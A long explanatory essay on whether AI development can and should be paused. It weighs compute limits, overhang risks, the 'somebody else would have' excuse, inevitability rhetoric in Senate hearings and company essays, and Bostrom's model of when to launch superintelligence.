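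A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have left most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 lawful, however well governments enforced it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of these models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. PauseAI's marker of 10²⁵ and MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ are stricter, but Kaplan didn't say how many of the models would have exceeded them.

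Chips still matter. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. A limit on all the compute a company may use for research could slow its progress even where a limit on single training runs does not.

### Whether research would continue under a halt

The calculation assumes that researchers keep improving algorithms at the same rate during the halt. A ban on large training runs would probably slow them by itself. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, and that some of the most important improvements have different effects at different scales. But he cites an earlier study by Barnett, which found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A limit on chips alone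 would therefore slow research without stopping it.

This is why MIRI would restrict research too. It admits that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but argues that without them ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. Progress can also come suddenly. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Another such discovery could undermine an agreement with little warning.

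Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Suppose effort falls to 10% and progress slows in proportion, so that a year's progress takes ten years. A limit of 10²⁶ would then permit the equivalent of only 1.4 × 10²⁶ after two years (6 to the power 0.2 is about 1.4). Progress might slow by less, since the remaining researchers could pick the most promising ideas. AI systems that do research could also replace much of the lost human effort, unless inspectors monitored how people used them.

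The premise that no halt could hold is therefore too strong for the next few years, if the United States and China both want a halt. The premise is much more plausible if the halt has to last several decades and restricts only chips. Restricting research as well might make a halt last longer, but nobody has tried to do that worldwide in a field this valuable.

### How governments could lose the option

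Barnett describes several ways governments could become unable to restrain AI by the time they decide to, and how hard each would be to reverse.

- **Chips spread too widely.** Legal sales and smuggling put more chips in more countries, until governments can no longer account for enough of them. He thinks this would be difficult to reverse. New factories outside the present supply chain would make it worse, though he doesn't expect a radically simpler way of making chips soon.
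- **Algorithms improve too far.** If a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model, limits on compute would be useless. This would be almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make the world forget a published method.
- **Somebody builds or releases a dangerous model.** Once developers publish a model for anyone to download, they can't recall it. Even if they keep it private, they have no reliable way to prove to a rival country that they have deleted every copy.
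- **Politics turns against restraint.** People may come to depend on AI, companies may gain influence, and war between the United States and China could rule out any agreement. Barnett considers some of these changes reversible, including companies' influence and a refusal to accept inspectors.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a dangerous successor. Amodei wrote in September that AI was already helping to build the next generation of AI. If today's models already help substantially, controlling training alone may no longer be enough, and inspectors would also have to watch how companies run their models.

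The paper identifies these dangers by reasoning and gives no date by which governments must act. Barnett concedes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or how to recognise a point of no return. He therefore recommends early steps that cost relatively little and don't stop AI development. Governments could require new chips to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, and keep chip-making equipment in countries likely to accept inspections. They could also require companies to report what their models can do. These steps would help even a government that never wanted a halt to slow AI or enforce safety rules.

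### The overhang argument

Opponents of a pause often argue that it would lead to a dangerous jump in capabilities when it ended. The argument has four steps.

1. During the pause, developers stop training more capable models, but manufacturers continue to make chips and researchers continue to improve algorithms.
2. The most capable model that somebody could build therefore moves further and further ahead of the most capable model that exists. This gap is the overhang.
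3. When the pause ends, developers use the accumulated chips and methods at once, and capabilities leap forward instead of rising gradually.
4. Safety researchers and the public have had no experience with the models in between, so the leap is more dangerous than steady progress would have been.

Bengio and colleagues report that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth and a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency both continued through a two-year pause, developers could then train a model with 900 times the effective compute of the last one (5² × 6² = 900). The factor would be 25 if the pause stopped research but not chip-making, and there would be no increase if it stopped both.

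This arithmetic probably overstates the jump. Developers have bought ever more chips partly to train larger models, and they would have less reason to do so during a pause. They would still buy some to serve a growing number of customers using existing models. The size of the overhang also depends on the rules. A six-month delay that affects only training leaves room for a small overhang, while MIRI's agreement would restrict research and let governments control chip production. Governments that can enforce a pause can also end it gradually, for example by raising the limit on training compute a little every few months.

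Even with the largest overhang, a pause wouldn't make AI arrive earlier, because developers would at most catch up with the level that steady progress would have reached by then. But people would have less time to adapt to each new level of capability, and that harm has to be weighed against what they learn during the pause. In Gan's model, compute grows throughout the pause and safety research continues. The probability of a catastrophe falls from 80% if both countries race to 27% with a joint pause of 12 months. With a 24-month pause it falls to 7%, but only if the danger ends once the first country safely reaches AI that surpasses the best human experts. If the second country's development remains dangerous after that, the probability with a 24-month pause is 79%, so the pause achieves almost nothing.

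Grace had also heard the more general argument that fast progress now makes later progress smoother, but she thought the opposite was also possible. The overhang argument is strongest against a pause that restricts only the largest training runs and then ends suddenly. It doesn't apply to a permanent halt, but a halt that collapsed after ten years could leave a very large overhang and no plan for managing it.

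### Other ways a pause could go wrong

Bostrom's models often favour a short pause at a late stage, but he also lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He doesn't estimate how likely they are. One of his weaker worries is that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban; Grace found the fear that research would never restart hard to understand. Three others are more serious.

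**The work could move to the military.** A national moratorium might exempt national security work, and researchers would then continue in secret, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. This is a strong objection to a ban that covers only civilian companies. An international agreement could cover military projects too, but governments would have to admit inspectors to some of their most sensitive sites. That is conceivable, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their mutual distrust.

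**The pause could come too early.** If nothing seems to improve during a pause, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it would do more good. Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have an AGI system to study. But by then, on Barnett's analysis, there may be a model that can run on a few chips and whose deletion nobody can verify. A pause at that point would teach researchers the most, but it would also be among the hardest to enforce. People who expect a pause to need years of outside enforcement therefore have reason to start it earlier than people who trust the leading developer to hold back.

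Bostrom also fears that unheeded warnings will discredit the people who give them. Events since 2023 are mildly reassuring. Laboratories ignored the call for a six-month pause and no catastrophe followed, yet three years later more than a thousand of their employees asked for the tools to slow AI down.

**Enforcement could threaten freedom.** A government that can track every advanced chip and question AI researchers about their work could abuse those powers. MIRI's team accepts that parts of its agreement could serve authoritarian ends, but argues that superintelligence is the greater danger because one to ten people might control it. That comparison is fair only if someone can control superintelligence, which the team doubts. For a reader who shares that doubt, the case for the agreement is that it could prevent extinction, and the surveillance is one of its drawbacks.

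Enforcing a halt would also become more intrusive over time. If researchers remain free to improve algorithms, governments would have to monitor ever smaller computers, possibly including those in people's homes. To leave home computers alone, they would have to restrict what researchers study. A long halt would therefore require either intrusive monitoring or limits on research, but a short pause might need little of either.

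Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for extra safety work, because this needs no new enforcement body and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months. A moratorium by one government could last longer, with a greater risk of militarisation and needless bureaucracy. A worldwide ban could reduce the military risk, but development would continue in the least cooperative countries if governments enforced the ban loosely, and it might become permanent or oppressive if they enforced it tightly.

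He also describes a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirm that their biggest AI data centres are idle. Inspectors would visit far fewer sites than under a worldwide halt, and the suspension could end before better algorithms did much to undermine it.

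## What an inevitability claim implies for responsibility and regulation

Even if somebody will build advanced AI whatever any one company or government decides, that alone doesn't show that developers do nothing wrong by building it or that lawmakers shouldn't try to restrict it. Some developers draw the first conclusion and some lawmakers draw the second, but both conclusions need further premises, several of which are doubtful.

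### "Somebody else would have"

The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton quit Google in 2023 and said he regretted his life's work because people could misuse it. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done it, "somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023). Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, said much the same about arms sales in 2002, according to Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will*. The same reasoning applied to AI has four steps.

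1. If this developer doesn't build advanced AI, another one will.
2. The result will then be no better.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes the result worse than it would otherwise have been.
4. So the developer does no wrong by building advanced AI.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else would do it anyway in a 1975 essay, available in an authorised Polish translation as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. Glover points out that the excuse would cover almost any crime, because somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer.

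Even so, he accepts the moral premise in step 3. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for students, explains his view that an act isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference. But Glover argues that such acts are rarer than they seem. A scientist who refuses the weapons job can look for more useful research that her replacement might never have done. Her refusal may also make weapons work less respectable among her colleagues, and she can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If she takes the job and secretly works slowly, she has to deceive her employer for years, and the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of her life.

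Glover admits that these effects won't always favour refusal. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other offer might do more good by accepting the job. By the same reasoning, a famous AI researcher probably achieves more by resigning than an unknown engineer does.

### Harm that people do together

The philosopher Derek Parfit rejects the moral premise that only the effects of single acts count. In an example from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person makes a difference, given what the other does. If the premise were true, neither would have done wrong, which Parfit considers absurd. He concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The people who do the harm are the smallest group who would have prevented it if they had all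 acted differently.

If five companies are racing to build superintelligence, each can say that the other four would build it anyway. On Parfit's view, the five are still responsible together if superintelligence causes a disaster, because the disaster would not have happened if all five had stopped. A company that makes accounting software is not part of the group, because the five stopping would have prevented the disaster whether or not it stopped too.

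Parfit's example, in which both gunmen fire, fits companies that are already building AI better than it fits a rival who might start later. His rule doesn't clearly cover a developer who says that some foreign government would step in if every company stopped, because that government has not yet acted. But few people would excuse a murderer because a second gunman was waiting to kill the same victim.

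Parfit also thinks that doing the best one can, given what others do, may not be enough. Someone who belongs to a group that could do better by acting together, and who could persuade the others to do so, ought to persuade them. An AI company that can't usefully stop alone may therefore still have a duty to seek an agreement. The employees who asked for pacing tools in July 2026 were acting in this spirit.

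He also warns against treating small chances as zero when the stakes are very high. Suppose one company's withdrawal has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, that chance amounts to 8,000 lives saved on average. The company would also have to count the chance that its withdrawal makes things worse, but it can't dismiss the question by saying it is only one company.

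Small contributions can add up in the same way. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls instead. No villager would miss one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm, even if that fraction is too small to notice by itself. Similarly, if 1,000 engineers together bring a dangerous AI system forward by a year, each has brought it forward by almost nine hours on average.

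### How complete the replacement would be

The excuse depends mostly on the assumption that other developers would fully replace one that stopped. The table shows what a developer could change by stopping if the replacement were incomplete.

| What somebody else would do | What stopping changes |
|---|---|
| Build the same AI at the same time, with the same care | Nothing by itself, though building may still be part of a joint harm |
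| Build it later | How long people have to prepare, and how long they wait for the benefits |
| Build it with fewer people or less money | How fast AI advances |
| Build it with less care | The danger, which may rise |

The philosopher William MacAskill measures the difference a person makes by subtracting what a replacement would have done. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014), a charity worker who saves ten lives a week makes a difference of one life a week, because the next candidate would have saved nine. MacAskill applies the same subtraction to harm, so in his view an engineer at a petrochemical company harms others through climate change only if she causes more emissions than the person who would otherwise have had her job. He doesn't extend this defence to hit men or child traffickers.

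Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that replacing someone usually sets off a chain of job changes. If a researcher turns down a job at an AI company, the company may hire somebody from a rival, which then has a vacancy to fill. At the end of the chain, either somebody enters the field who would otherwise have stayed out, or the field has one researcher fewer. A refusal can therefore slow AI a little even though the company fills the post.

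Hinton may be right that somebody else would have done his work, but they might have done it years later, so he may still have sped up the arrival of modern AI.

### The careful developer

Some developers say they make the world safer by building advanced AI, because somebody less careful would otherwise build it first. Amodei's "race to the top" is partly a claim of this type.

One of Parfit's cases supports the idea that inevitability can reduce responsibility for a harm. An enemy has tricked a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. A second person can save somebody else's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks the second person should do so, because the poisoned man is no worse off. A careful AI developer is in a similar position if other people have already made dangerous AI certain. But leading companies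 can't easily claim that others alone are responsible, since their rivals are racing partly in response to them.

The defence also depends on how likely a replacement is. Suppose AI from a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and AI from its replacement has a 20% chance. If a replacement is certain, the careful developer halves the risk by building. But if there is only a 40% chance that anyone else would build it, the risk without the careful developer is 8% (0.4 × 20%), and building raises it to 10%. With these figures, building lowers the risk only if replacement is more than 50% likely. In general, the probability of replacement must exceed the careful developer's risk divided by the replacement's risk. A developer whose AI has an 18% risk, only slightly below its rival's 20%, would need to be more than 90% sure that the rival would replace it.

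A new AI company may also add a competitor instead of replacing one. MacAskill's engineer fills a post that exists anyway, whereas a company's founder creates new ones. *Racing to the Precipice* models an AI race in which more competitors increase the danger. Suppose the careful company wins the race a third of the time, and the added competition raises the risk from its rivals' AI from 20% to 25%. The total risk is then ⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 25% = 20%, the same as if the careful company had never existed.

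This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the benefits of AI and any good influence the company has on its rivals or on the law, but it shows that being more careful than the competition isn't enough. A company that relies on this defence should be able to say how likely another company would be to replace it and how much its presence speeds up the race.

Some researchers would refuse to build dangerous AI even if their refusal made matters slightly worse. Glover discusses a principle from Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not with one's own help. He objects that other people may suffer because someone refused to take part in wrongdoing. He adds that judging an act is different from judging a person, so one can admire a researcher who resigns and still think she would have done more good by staying. This is a fair reply to critics who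 think that nobody decent should work at an AI company, but it defends only those who really do more good by staying.

### What senators heard about inevitability

Belief in inevitability also affects how lawmakers think about their own job. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the 21 witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages from about 15 hours of testimony into themes, looking for beliefs about AI that the participants shared.

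Leach found three beliefs. The first is that AI will bring tremendous benefits in fields such as medicine and climate. The second is that AI is inevitable. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" because anyone can obtain the algorithms and send software across the world at the press of a button. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is the belief that American companies build AI that promotes American values, so the government should protect their lead and regulate lightly.

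Leach argues that senators took up the industry's claims and dropped its caveats. Sam Altman of OpenAI said at the first hearing that his company's tools might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems couldn't yet. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that caveat. He also said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI development to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Leach concludes that Blumenthal's belief in inevitability kept him from considering laws to slow AI.

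The cancer example is good evidence that a caveat disappeared between one hearing and the next, although Blumenthal could have heard the claim elsewhere. The genie metaphor is much weaker evidence of industry influence, because Senator Cory Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally didn't testify until the third. Enthusiasm for AI's benefits also came from outside the companies. Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2023 call for a pause, told the senators that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

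Blumenthal's comparison to a gold rush can also support the opposite conclusion, since a lack of law enforcement is normally a reason to provide it. In September 2023, less than two months after that hearing, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to get a licence from an independent body. He evidently didn't expect a pause but still wanted strict rules.

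Leach coded the passages alone, so nobody tested whether a second reader would find the same themes, and she doesn't report how often each appeared. She also set out to look for industry influence, and she starts from a critical view of AI, which holds that models copy and predict but don't learn. Her appendix places Yoshua Bengio partly in the technology industry, though he too had signed the call for a pause. The hearings are also early; by September 2026, state lawmakers were asking laboratories to negotiate a framework for pacing. Her study is better evidence that these beliefs were common at the hearings than that the industry introduced them.

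### Inevitability in company essays and rival manifestos

Company leaders also describe the future to the public. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. In this field, an "imaginary" is a shared picture of a desirable future that institutions promote in public and that science and technology are supposed to bring about.

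Barkett finds the same four moves in both essays. Each writer distances himself from hype but then makes enormous predictions, and presents advanced AI as the next stage of history. Each also mentions risks without changing his forecast, and describes a future that seems to need companies like his own while saying almost nothing about commercial interests. For example, Altman writes of "the path to the Intelligence Age", and Barkett observes that a path has a destination whether or not anybody chooses to walk it. Altman also sums up decades of research and investment as "deep learning worked", which makes a long series of human decisions look like a fact of nature.

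Barkett's evidence about Amodei is weaker on this point. The passage he quotes is mainly about democracy and the rule of law, and in it Amodei says humanity was heading toward these "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Amodei's January 2026 essay is a much clearer example, because it traced the inevitability of powerful AI back to the invention of the transistor.

Barkett calls the imaginary compulsory because two rivals with different styles and attitudes to risk wrote essays with the same structure. He infers that their position in the industry led them to it. That is possible, but two essays aren't enough to rule out imitation or a shared wish to attract investors, as he partly acknowledges. He also has no evidence about how readers reacted. His reading does show that a writer can leave out alternatives without arguing against them. A reader could finish either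 essay without learning that slower or publicly directed AI development was an option.

People who fear or oppose the industry make strong predictions too. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos and finds a form of determinism in each. MIRI, which warns of human extinction, expects catastrophe unless governments step in. The investor Marc Andreessen, who celebrates technological acceleration, expects abundance if governments stay out of the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants marginalised communities to have more say over technology, expects AI to deepen inequality unless people resist.

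But each of these predictions comes with a condition. Someone who shouts that a bus will hit you unless you step back believes that you can step back. MIRI's warning is conditional too, since MIRI has drafted a treaty to prevent the outcome it predicts. Oldenburg and Papyshev call such views fatalistic, but a fatalist would think the treaty pointless. Their comparison shows that sweeping forecasts are common on every side, not only among people with something to sell, but it doesn't show that MIRI or DAIR thinks nobody can stop AI.

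### How the prediction can make itself true

A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money, whereas a forecast of an eclipse has no effect on the moon. Predictions about AI can also help bring about what they predict, in at least two ways.

Claiming that AI is inevitable can help make it so. Barkett draws on research into technological expectations, which finds that a confident promise attracts investment, skilled people and public legitimacy, all of which make the promise easier to keep. Governments can contribute too. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite an earlier study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. The study described a lock-in, in which governments need a return on their investments and need to fulfil the promises they have made.

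An inevitability claim can also come true by changing what competitors expect of each other. In the two-player example of pacing and racing, suppose the shared loss from a race is 2. Each developer then does better by pacing only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will pace. If both are 60% sure, both pace. But if repeated claims that nobody will slow down reduce their confidence to 40%, both race, which makes the claims correct. An observer might then take the race as proof that restraint was always impossible, even though both developers would have paced if they had trusted each other slightly more.

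Glover describes a similar process, which he calls a spiral. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, so even fewer buy it. Spirals can also go upwards, as when a small party wins enough votes for others to take it seriously. He warns that people usually can't tell where a spiral will begin. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 and Anthropic's longer delay might have started an upward one, but both companies also had security problems to fix.

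Predicting that AI development is inevitable doesn't always help to make it so. If developers think the danger is small, they will race whatever they expect their rivals to do, and the prediction would come true even if nobody had made it. A prediction can also lead people to prevent the outcome. MIRI, for example, publishes its warnings in the hope that governments will act and prove them wrong. A critic who calls an inevitability claim self-fulfilling therefore has to show that developers would have slowed down if they had expected others to do the same.

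### Unstoppable but easily stifled

Leach noticed that industry witnesses at the hearings described AI as inevitable, but also as so fragile that anything beyond light regulation might stop its progress. For instance, Dally said the genie was out of the bottle, while Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses so that Congress would not hinder innovation.

This isn't a contradiction if different people hold the two views, as Dally and Montgomery may have. One person can also hold both consistently, since AI might be unstoppable worldwide but easy to drive out of one country, or certain to arrive eventually but easy to delay. Strict rules might also badly hurt small companies while large ones carry on, which was roughly Altman's worry when he asked senators to protect smaller developers and open-source models.

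However, each way of removing the contradiction weakens the case against restricting AI. If a law could drive AI out of one country, then similar laws in every country that can build frontier AI could slow it everywhere, and the main obstacle is getting governments to agree. If a law could delay AI, then governments have the power to slow it and a pause is possible, so opponents of a pause have to argue that the delay would do more harm than good. If rules mainly hurt small companies, lawmakers can exempt those companies and restrict only the most expensive training runs.

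### Strict rules for a technology that is coming anyway

AI companies gain if lawmakers believe that nobody can stop them. That is a reason to check the evidence independently, especially where the companies hold most of it, but it doesn't make the claim any more or less true. The speakers may also be sincere. Hinton repeated the excuse after he had left Google and had little to gain from it. Barkett says he is not accusing Amodei of bad faith, and Amodei has since changed his mind about whether AI can be slowed.

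Even if the inevitability claim is true, it is a much weaker argument against regulation than the people who make it often want it to be. People will presumably go on making medicines and aircraft, and governments regulate both strictly. Lawmakers can decide who may train a frontier model, what tests it must pass, who pays for the damage it causes and where companies may use it, without assuming that they can prevent AI development. If they are sure that somebody will build a dangerous technology, they have more reason to prepare for it early.

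Governments have drawn very different conclusions from similar assumptions. Oldenburg and Papyshev find deterministic thinking in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used 10²⁶ operations of training compute as a trigger for regulation. They also find it in President Trump's 2025 order, which treated AI as a race that the United States might lose because of regulation. They say that Britain's AI Security Institute studies the dangers of AI models because it accepts that the models will inevitably become more powerful.

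Inevitability counts against some rules. Dally was right that governments can't recall software that people have already copied around the world, so a law that tried to abolish today's published models would fail. But his point doesn't apply to models that nobody has trained yet. Strict rules in a single country might also send developers elsewhere, which is a reason to design the rules with other governments, or to begin with requirements that companies would accept to keep their customers in that country.

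## The cost of delay measured in lives

Supporters of the benefits argument often measure the harm of a halt by the deaths that AI could have prevented. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen claimed that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and that it is a form of murder when people die because an AI that would have saved them was blocked. Bostrom published a far more careful version of the argument in February 2026, with a mathematical model of how soon people alive today should want superintelligence.

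### What a year of delay gives up

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative you give up by making it. If a new medicine would save 10,000 lives a year, a regulator who spends an extra year testing it gives up 10,000 lives, although nobody can name the people who died.

But the alternative to delay is releasing the medicine with whatever dangers it has. If there is a 10% chance that the untested medicine would kill 200,000 patients, the expected death toll from releasing it early is 20,000, and a test that could reveal the danger is worth the wait. Andreessen's claim leaves out that slowing AI down also avoids whatever risks come with faster AI.

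The word "murder" adds a moral claim to the arithmetic. Most people think killing somebody is worse than failing to save them. A ban goes beyond failing to save people, because it forcibly stops others who might have found a cure. But a developer who releases dangerous AI may kill people directly, so the distinction doesn't clearly favour faster development.

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. A one-year delay would lead to that many deaths only if superintelligence were certain to be safe and would have saved everybody from its first day. About 8 billion people are alive today, so each percentage point taken off the risk of extinction would save 80 million of them on average. Even a delay that led to 62 million deaths would therefore save more lives than it lost if it lowered that risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If it didn't lower the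 risk at all, it would save no one. Judging a delay therefore requires an estimate of how much safer a year of extra work would make AI, as well as the daily death toll.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, which he thinks is a better analogy than some critics' comparison with Russian roulette. In his example, a patient with advanced heart disease may live for several more months without an operation, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation brings a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Waiting may make sense if a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

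The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choice. Bostrom had planned to analyse the timing from an impersonal view too, but left that for future work that he says may never happen.

His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. He takes the average person to have 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy and the median age of the world's population. He assumes that superintelligence would hold everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007). If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everybody, launching raises average life expectancy when

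(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would be 33% (1 − 40/60).

The general formula uses the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₀, and after a successful one, *m*₁. It also weights the quality of life before and after, as *q*₀ and *q*₁. Launching now is better than never launching when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

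If life after the launch is twice as good as life today, the 33% threshold rises to 67%, while the 97% threshold rises only to 98.6%.

One reader of the paper pointed out that the arithmetic is the same if the launch is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% very long lives. Almost everyone would find that abhorrent. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thought that killing people by lottery might differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the lottery's outcome would be very unequal. The reader's point still counts against relying on averages. The lottery would at least leave survivors who could have children, while the original gamble has a 97% chance of killing everyone.

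### How long to wait

Developers could also launch superintelligence later, after more work on safety. Waiting makes the launch less dangerous, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom therefore looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the most remaining years of life on average.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls continuously at a rate *k*. If developers launch after *t* years, the average person can expect to live for

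E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*kt*))/*m*₁

years. The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second part is the probability of surviving until the launch, times the probability that it goes well, times the average length of life afterwards (1/*m*₁). E(*t*) is highest where its rate of change is zero. After cancelling the common factors, this gives

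*m*₁ − *m*₀ + (*m*₀ + *k*) × risk = 0, or risk = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*).

With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and *k* = 0.1, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes about nine and a half years to fall that far. Bostrom's figure is 9.4 years because he assumes the risk falls by 10% each year, which gives a slightly higher *k* of 0.105. If the risk is already below 19%, the best choice in the model is to launch at once.

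When the risk is 19%, waiting one more year loses about as many lives as it saves. About 2.5% of people die during that year, and 81% of them would otherwise have gone on to very long lives, so the loss is about 2% of the population. Waiting also lowers the risk by about a tenth, or 1.9 percentage points, which saves about 2% of the population.

Waiting 9.4 years is still much better than launching at a 50% risk. An immediate launch gives each person a 50% chance of a very long life. If developers wait, 79% of people live to see the launch and it has an 81% chance of success, so the chance of a very long life rises to 64%.

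The best wait varies a great deal with the starting risk and the speed of safety research:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
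| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense in this model only if the starting risk is high and safety research advances at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, the risk soon becomes low enough to accept, and if it is very slow, people gain little by waiting and may die first. This is why the model favors an immediate launch when the risk is 80% and never falls, though few people would accept that as advice.

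The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, or about 200 million out of 8 billion. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8% a year. A young population can have 40 years left on average and still have a low death rate now, because most people die old. If the death rate stayed at today's level, the same formula would give a wait of about 20 years instead of 9.4. The right answer lies between these figures, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

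### Impatience, better lives and caution

Many people care less about a benefit the further away it is. Economists represent this with a discount rate, which reduces a benefit's value by a fixed percentage for each year it is delayed. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3% a year lengthens the best wait before launch from 9.4 years to 11.3. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the same discount rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

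The 97% threshold depends heavily on not discounting future years, so it should be much less persuasive to anyone who accepts ordinary discounting. With a 3% discount rate, an average of 1,400 more years is worth about 33 years today, and an average of 40 more years is worth about 18. Launching now is then better than never launching only if the risk is below about 44% (1 − 18.2/32.6).

If life after the launch is twice as good as life today, however, the wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. Impatience can then favour an earlier launch, because each year of delay also postpones the better life. Making the later life a thousand times better would change the wait little further, because by then the main concern is reaching that life at all.

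People also dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once. He models this by making each extra year of life worth less than the one before, using a formula that health economists have fitted to people's answers about length of life. With his medium setting, the wait before launch rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and developers still launch at a 21% risk of killing everybody.

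That setting is only mildly cautious. Under it, doubling a person's remaining life (counted in discounted, quality-adjusted years) makes that life about 1.67 times as valuable. Somebody with these preferences would risk immediate death for a doubling if the chance of success exceeded 60%. People who would refuse that gamble at a 40% risk of death are more cautious than the model assumes, and should want to wait longer.

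### Fast development, then a brief pause

Safety research may also speed up once there is a real system to study. Bostrom distinguishes the time before developers can build AGI from any deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. During the pause, researchers could examine the system, test how it fails and use it to help with their work. He expects them to progress rapidly at first, then more slowly once they have solved the easier problems.

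In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once AGI exists, it falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 10% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, which covers the two periods when the risk falls fastest. By the end of the pause, the risk is about 15%. If it starts at 20%, the best pause is less than four months.

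If people could also choose how quickly AGI arrived, they would often do best to hurry. In the same scenario with a starting risk of 20%, the best plan is to reach AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but he stresses that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do harm.

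This advice depends on the burst of progress he expects after AGI arrives, which is a plausible guess. It also depends on a pause being possible at that moment. If competition is fierce, a company that hurries to AGI may be unable to wait 1.3 years without being overtaken. The world would then have given up years of safety research before AGI without getting the research time a pause was meant to provide.

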